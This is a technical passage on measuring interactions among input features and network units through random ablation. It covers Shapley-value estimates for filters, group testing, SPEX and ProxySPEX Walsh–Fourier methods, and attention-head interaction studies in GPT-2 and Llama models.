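Giving each feature a single score works less well for longer inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) cites earlier results on language models in which SHAP scores had an R² below 0 when used to predict the output for randomly masked inputs, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. The test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, since Shapley values are meant to divide one prediction among the features, not to predict the output for every mask. *ProxySPEX* therefore also compares its own method, which includes interactions, with LASSO, a regression that sets many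 of the scores to zero. LASSO did better than SHAP, but it still adds up single scores and so can't represent interactions, and its accuracy levelled off as the number of runs grew.

### Shapley values for units

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3 by removing filters in random orders, replacing each removed filter's output with its mean. They used two shortcuts. First, they stopped removing filters once the model's accuracy fell below a threshold, and gave the remaining filters no credit for that order. Second, they stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples by about 91%.

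Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The method can also find harmful units. In a network that classified faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

The calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, but their other figures imply about a tenth of that, since they sampled 3,000 orders and mostly stopped before 1,500 removals. Stopping early avoided most of the computation because the network fails after a small fraction of its filters are removed. A filter is equally likely to appear anywhere in the order, so about 90% of the time it is removed after the model has already stopped working. Its Shapley value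 therefore almost entirely reflects its effect in a lightly damaged network, scaled down by a factor of about ten.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, avoid the broken models by ablating only 5% or 10% of the units in each run. They fit a regression that scores each unit, and test how well the scores predict the results of new random ablations. For 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, another image classifier, they used 100,000 runs. The predictions correlated at 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of single ablations. Single ablation would have taken less than a quarter as many runs, but it measures each filter's effect in an otherwise intact model, while the test used models missing 5% of their filters.

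A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. The scores are also specific to the level of ablation at which they were fitted. In a smaller classifier, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated filters rose from 10% to 15%.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to find the heads that carry information from an image to the text. When heads were ablated one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. Regression on random groups of heads gave an average R² above 0.77 in all ten models tested, so a sum of single-head scores predicts a group's effect fairly well here. One likely reason is that the ablation blocks only what a head reads from the image and leaves the rest of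 the language model working. Removing the behaviour also took many more heads than reproducing it, which suggests that many heads are redundant.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the current leader on the circuit-finding benchmark MIB, combines random subset sizes with gradients. At each training step, it picks a random number k and mostly keeps the k units with the highest scores so far, while blending the others towards their values on a contrasting prompt. A backward pass then adjusts all the scores to preserve the original answer. The method scored 5.6 on MIB, and the runner-up scored 1.95. A circuit that exactly matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so the method's circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the metric and add another metric based on whether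 the circuit gets the answer right. The unit scores show which units to keep together, and don't estimate any unit's average effect.

### Testing units in groups

If only a few units matter, an experimenter can search for them by elimination. Kramár and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The first, called Blocks, divides the units into random groups, ablates each group, and then tests the members of the most damaging groups one at a time. If only one of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small matters, and they are divided into 192 groups of 192, finding it takes 192 runs to test the groups and at most 192 more to test the neurons in the most damaging group.

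The second method, Hierarchical, divides groups into smaller groups. Splitting into three at each level would find the same neuron in about 30 runs, with three runs at each of ten levels. In this ideal case, splitting into three takes the fewest runs. When many neurons matter, the search has to follow many branches and saves fewer runs.

When the effects of units in a group cancel, as those of heads in a layer can, the search leaves the group until last even if it contains important units. Two neurons with large opposite effects rarely end up in the same random group, but many small effects can together offset a large one, especially in the large groups near the top of a hierarchy. In a group of 250 neurons with independent effects of 0.01 in either direction, the total typically differs from zero by about 0.16, enough to offset another neuron's effect of that size.

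Redundancy causes a different failure. If two redundant neurons are in different groups, ablating either group has no effect. If they share a group, ablating it causes a drop of 1, but ablating its members one at a time has no effect. Random masks handle both cancellation and redundancy better because the units ablated together change from run to run. Some runs ablate only one of two cancelling neurons, and some ablate both members of a redundant pair.

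In the Pythia tests described earlier, subset sampling and both kinds of grouping beat patching in random order but did not beat AtP. Kramár and colleagues suggest these alternatives mainly for large units such as whole layers, where gradients may be less reliable and there are too many positions in the text to patch each one. They recommend Blocks, which is easy to interpret, for a single pair of prompts, and subset sampling for many prompts, because grouping takes more computation as the number of prompts grows.

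### Bounding what a gradient screen missed

Subset sampling can also check for large effects that AtP missed. After an experimenter has used AtP* to choose, say, 1,024 units for exact patching, some lower-ranked units may still have a large effect. Kramár and colleagues sample random subsets of the remaining units to calculate an upper limit on the size of any such effect.

For each remaining unit, they test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose variances may differ:

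t = (θ − |score|) / standard error

A large t means that the unit's score is too low to be consistent with an effect of θ. They then look for the smallest θ that they can reject for every unit. With many runs, the limit at 99.9% confidence is roughly the largest value of |score| + 3.09 × standard error over all the units. If the standard error is 0.01 and the largest |score| is 0.04, no remaining unit has an effect above about 0.07. They don't need to correct for testing thousands of units, because the conclusion requires rejecting θ for every unit.

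The limit falls as the number of runs grows. In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, it fell fairly early to the size of the largest effect AtP* had actually missed. For a large set of prompts, the check took far less compute than patching 1,024 units on every prompt.

The guarantee assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed and that interactions barely affect them. With p = 0.01, a unit with a drop of 0.5 would score 0 if its pair interactions added up to −50 and it had no higher-order interactions, so it would wrongly pass the test. The limit also applies only to the effects of ablating one unit at a time, so a dormant backup head, which causes no drop when ablated alone, can pass too.

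## Recovering a few strong interactions from a limited number of runs

The averages in the last section give each unit one score, which blends all the interactions it takes part in. The same kind of data can also identify particular interactions. Each data point pairs a mask, recording which features or units are on, with the resulting output. The difficulty is the number of candidates, since 1,000 features form 166,667,500 sets of one, two or three. If only a hundred or so of these sets matter, an experimenter can find them without testing each one.

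### Writing the output as a sum over sets

Give each unit a sign x, which is +1 when the unit is on and −1 when it is off. The output for any mask is then a sum with one term for every set of units T:

output = Σ F(T) × (product of the signs of the units in T)

This is the Walsh–Fourier form, and the number F(T) is the coefficient of T. For the redundant pair from earlier, where either unit is enough, it is:

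min(1, h1 + h2) = ¾ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ − ¼x₁x₂

The terms add up to ¾ + ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 1 with both units on and ¾ − ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0 with both off. Each coefficient is the average, over all masks, of the output times the product of the signs in T. For the pair, this average is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −¼.

Each of these coefficients is an average over every on/off setting of the other units. A single unit's coefficient is half its Banzhaf value, and a pair's coefficient is −¼ times the average of its interaction I. For the ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues studied, each pair's interaction is averaged over the 256 settings of the other eight heads.

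In this form, the variance of the output across all masks equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The redundant pair's outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which have a variance of 3/16, and the two single terms and the pair term each contribute 1/16. A model with no pair term can therefore explain at most two thirds of the variance.

Small measurement errors also stay small in this form, whereas the alternating sums that define I(T) amplify them. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that an earlier algorithm for finding a few large I(T) interactions failed in practice for this reason.

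As with I(T), rewriting the output saves no runs by itself. The savings come from assuming that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that the large ones mostly involve few features (low order).

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) uses both assumptions. Kang and colleagues designed it for input features such as words, sentences and image patches. To switch a word off, they replace it with a placeholder token.

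Suppose an experimenter has three features and runs only four of the eight masks, one with all three features on and three with a single feature on. In all four, x₃ equals x₁x₂, so the experimenter can't tell the term for feature 3 from the term for features 1 and 2 together. Multiplying each output by x₃ and averaging gives F(3) + F(1, 2). The other six coefficients combine in pairs in the same way. If only one of the two coefficients in a sum is large, the experimenter learns its approximate size but not which set it belongs to.

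Running the four masks again with feature 1 flipped shows which coefficient is large. The flip reverses the sign of every term that contains feature 1, so the sum becomes F(3) − F(1, 2). If the sum keeps its sign, the large coefficient belongs to feature 3, and if the sign reverses, it belongs to the pair. With three features this takes all eight masks and saves no runs, but the savings grow quickly with more features.

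For 1,000 features, SPEX uses eight switches and links each feature to a random subset of them. Whether a feature is on depends on whether an odd or even number of its switches are on. The eight switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings, which give 256 masks and 256 sums of coefficients. Each sum includes a huge number of coefficients, but if only about a hundred are large, many sums contain exactly one large coefficient.

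SPEX then repeats the 256 masks with different groups of features flipped. Each repetition shows whether the set for the large coefficient in a sum contains an odd or even number of the flipped features. Ten well-chosen groups are enough to identify one feature among 1,000, because ten odd-or-even results can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Identifying a set of up to five features takes 55 groups.

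Kang and colleagues take these groups from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code that receivers normally use to work out which few bits of a message were corrupted. SPEX does the same calculation, treating the features in the interaction as the corrupted bits. Smaller coefficients in the same sum can make some answers wrong. Decoding is still guaranteed to succeed if the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong answers is at most five, so SPEX can identify a pair despite three wrong answers.

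Two large coefficients sometimes fall in the same sum, so SPEX uses three random arrangements of switches. With 100 large coefficients and 256 sums, about 68% of the coefficients are alone in their sum in any one arrangement, and about 97% are alone in at least one of the three. Once SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums that contain it in the other arrangements. This can leave another coefficient alone in its sum, so the algorithm repeats these steps until it finds no more coefficients.

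The total is 3 arrangements × 56 versions × 256 masks = 43,008 runs. That is about one run for every 3,900 candidate sets of up to three features. SPEX can also find sets of four and five features, and including those brings the number of candidates to 8.3 trillion. The masks don't depend on earlier results, so all the runs can happen in parallel.

### Accuracy on long inputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by predicting a model's output for 10,000 new random masks of each input. The table gives the average R² for a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative:

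| Words in the review | Single-word scores | Single words and all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | not run | 0.82 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not run | 0.71 |

SPEX used an average of only 82 coefficients for the longest reviews, but it left 29% of the variance unexplained, so it missed many smaller effects or some larger ones it couldn't decode.

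Listing every candidate interaction works about as well as SPEX when the input is short enough to allow it. Including all triples gave an R² of 0.98 for reviews of 16 to 31 words, slightly better than SPEX. SPEX scored 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but this is weak evidence for the method, because its budget for a 14-word review is 21,504 runs, more than the 16,384 possible masks.

On tasks where a language model answers questions about a passage, SPEX raised R² from 0.29 to 0.58 for passages of 32 to 63 words. For passages of 256 to 511 words, R² rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

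Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate why GPT-4o mini fails a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler and colleagues report that replacing them with words like "tram" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero, which confirms that the four words together matter more than "trolley" alone, although replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked too.

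### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs for one prompt is a lot for a large model. ProxySPEX needs fewer because it makes a third assumption, called hierarchy: if a set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, classifying reviews and matching images to captions. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, more than 80% were. Sets with only one feature inflate this figure, because removing that feature leaves the empty set, which counts as a match whenever the constant term is large. But a stricter measure, which requires the coefficients of all subsets to be among the largest, also supported the assumption.

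The method runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and they take little compute compared with a language model. The method then converts the trees exactly into Walsh–Fourier form and keeps the largest coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough in Butler and colleagues' tests.

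The redundant pair shows how the conversion works. A tree for it first checks h1. If h1 is on, the output is 1. If h1 is off, the tree checks h2, and the output is ½ + ½x₂. The average of the two branches is ¾ + ¼x₂, and half their difference is ¼ − ¼x₂. Multiplying the half-difference by x₁ and adding the average gives ¾ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ − ¼x₁x₂, the same formula as before.

Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one feature at a time. A tree is likely to find a pair if one member has an effect by itself, since it can split on that feature first and then on the other within each branch. The trees did poorly on an artificial function that Butler and colleagues built from ten interactions of order five, without any of their subsets.

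ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. It also predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the regression on single-feature scores, and the gap widened with more runs.

The tenfold saving may not extend to 1,000 features. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n features. For an image and caption with 70 features, that is about 860 to 3,400 runs, compared with 27,648 for SPEX at its usual setting. For 1,000 features, it would be about 20,000 to 80,000 runs, compared with 43,008 for SPEX. They tested prompts with at most 512 features.

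ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which can differ from those of the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction that uses the same runs to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors. The resulting method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction works best for single effects and pairs. For larger sets it can make the estimates worse, because its variance can grow like n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs, where n is the number of features or units and k is the size of the set. For triples among 144 heads, n² is 20,736, so the correction would need many more than 20,736 runs to be reliable.

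### Interactions among attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. They studied three groups of three layers, one near the beginning of the model, one near the middle and one near the end. Each group had 96 heads. For each group, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Testing one subset took 1.7 seconds on an H100 GPU, so each group took about two and a half hours.

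They then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the 111 remaining questions. The models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than both those pruned with LASSO and the best of 5,000 randomly pruned models. Some beat the full model. With only 111 questions, an accuracy between 50% and 75% has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so small differences could be noise.

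In the early layers, the heads' effects were mostly additive. Interactions were stronger in the later layers, and most were between heads in the same layer. The ablation method may have created some of these interactions. When Butler and colleagues zeroed heads in a layer, they scaled up the remaining ones to compensate, doubling them if half were zeroed. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer were on, even if the heads did not otherwise interact. They used the same scaling at every depth, though, so the scaling doesn't easily explain why interactions were stronger in later layers.

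The experiment didn't save runs compared with testing every pair. Ablating all 96 heads singly and in pairs, plus one intact run, would take 4,657 runs. The results from random subsets apply to a model that has lost about half the heads in these layers, so they are more useful for pruning than for understanding the intact model.

### Measuring groups of units

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) recommends starting with an additive model, testing it on new masks, and adding interactions only if they improve the predictions.

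Erramilli first tried this on an artificial function of 64 units with two single-unit effects and two pair interactions. The 64 units and their 2,016 pairs give 2,080 possible terms. A method that repeatedly adds the term that best explains the remaining error recovered both interactions from 64 to 72 group measurements, depending on the size of the intervention. Testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements. Models without pair terms explained less than half of the variance, however many measurements they used.

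The next test used 13 heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative name movers. Erramilli measured 240 subsets of these heads on 256 pairs of names, using one sentence template and mean ablation. The basic model predicted the output from the number of heads ablated in each group, treating the three groups' effects as additive. Adding terms for pairs of groups changed its R² on held-out subsets as follows:

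| Interaction added | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.752 |
| Name movers and backups | 0.774 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 0.887 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.907 |

The most useful interaction term is the one between the name movers and the negative name movers, rather than the one between the name movers and their backups. The negative name movers suppress the correct name, mainly when the name movers are promoting it. In a related experiment with eight types of prompt, ablating the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers were intact, but by only 0.44 after they had been ablated.

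The backups still matter when whole groups are missing. In the same experiment, the interaction between the name movers and backups was about 1.08, compared with 1.83 between the name movers and negative heads. Yet adding the interaction with the backups to the predictive model raised R² by only 0.022. Erramilli explains that an interaction can be strong when two whole groups are removed and still contribute little to the average prediction, because few of the tested subsets remove nearly all of both groups.

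With only 13 heads, Erramilli could have tested all 8,192 subsets on the same prompts in about 35 minutes at 1,000 runs a second.

An additive model was enough to predict the effects of combined pushes to Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. Erramilli pushed the activations along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured how strongly Qwen favoured refusing a request over complying. On new combinations of pushes, the additive model had an R² of 0.983. Adding all 28 pairwise interactions raised R² to 0.984 but slightly increased the average absolute error. The experiment didn't ablate any units, so it doesn't show that heads or neurons in Qwen have additive effects.

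### When sparsity or low order fails

Parity is sparse but not low order. In the Walsh–Fourier form of the parity of 20 features, only the constant and the coefficient for all 20 features together are non-zero, so a regression on singles, pairs and triples can't detect it. The trees in ProxySPEX have no basis for choosing a first split, because no single feature has an average effect. SPEX misses it at its usual setting, which can't decode sets of more than five features. Raising that limit to 20 would take about 170,000 runs for 1,000 features, which is feasible, but the experimenter would need a reason to look for such a large set.

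Sparsity depends on how the experimenter writes the function as well as on the network. Suppose the output is 1 only when all of 20 units are on. For the same function of 20 features, I(T), measured by switching features on from an empty input, is nonzero only for the full set of 20. In Walsh–Fourier form, the function has 2²⁰ coefficients, over a million, all the same tiny size.

The order of an interaction depends on the choice of units. Erramilli compiled a small transformer to detect A followed by B. The detector's effect is additive if the units include the finished detector. If they include only the current and previous letters, an additive model explains about half of the detector's variance, and adding pairwise terms explains all of it.

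At first sight, evidence about trained networks also challenges the low-order assumption. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks for images, text, 3D shapes and tables. They found strong low-order and high-order interactions but weak ones in the middle. However, they use "order" in a different sense. They always test a pair of features, and the order m is the number of other features present during the test:

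I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average of [v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)] over all sets S of m other features

Here v is the output with only the listed features present. Pair interactions were strongest when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the other features were present, and weakest near 50%.

We can't tell from this measure whether the interactions in the network involve two features or many. If the output depends only on x₁x₂, the network has a single interaction of order two, and the pair's interaction has the same strength for every m. If the output is the parity of all the features, the network has a single interaction of the highest possible order, but every pair's interaction still has the same strength for every m, because the bracket is 2 when m is odd and −2 when m is even.

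Random masks that keep each feature with probability ½ nearly always keep close to half of them. With 1,000 features, more than 99% of masks keep between 450 and 550. A pair's Walsh–Fourier coefficient therefore mostly reflects how the pair interacts when about half the input is present, which is where Deng and colleagues found interactions to be weakest. The same pair may interact much more strongly when nearly all the input is present, which is usually the case the experimenter wants to explain.

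### Accuracy on masks the fit has not seen

Good predictions on new random masks are evidence for a fitted model. New masks can also expose interactions that only seemed to fit the original data. In one of Erramilli's tests, an irrelevant unit was on and off in exactly the same training masks as a relevant one, so either could explain the results. New masks in which the two units differed helped rule out the irrelevant one.

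But R² measures average performance over the masks used in the test. Suppose ten units are all backups for one another, so the output falls by 5 only when all ten are off, and everything else makes the output vary with a standard deviation of 1. Random masks turn off all ten units once in 1,024 runs on average, so a model that predicts everything else perfectly but ignores the backups still has an R² of about 0.98. With 20 such units, the combination occurs about once in a million runs. A test with 10,000 masks has about a 1% chance of including it, so the same model will most likely have an R² of 1.

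Testing on more masks helps only slowly. If a model predicts the output correctly for all 10,000 random masks, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 0.03% of masks. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 0.03% of all masks is still about 7 × 10³⁹ combinations. The model could fail on every combination that ablates four or fewer heads, because there are only about 18 million of those and random masks that ablate about half the heads essentially never produce one.

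An experimenter who cares about small ablations should therefore fit and test on masks that ablate few units. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) first zeroed 32 heads in each of 256 masks, then only 8 in each of 1,024 masks to reduce the effect of widespread damage. It also ranked heads by single ablations and ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of each group of five top-ranked heads. These ablations reveal every interaction within the group when the rest of the model is intact, but none with heads outside it.
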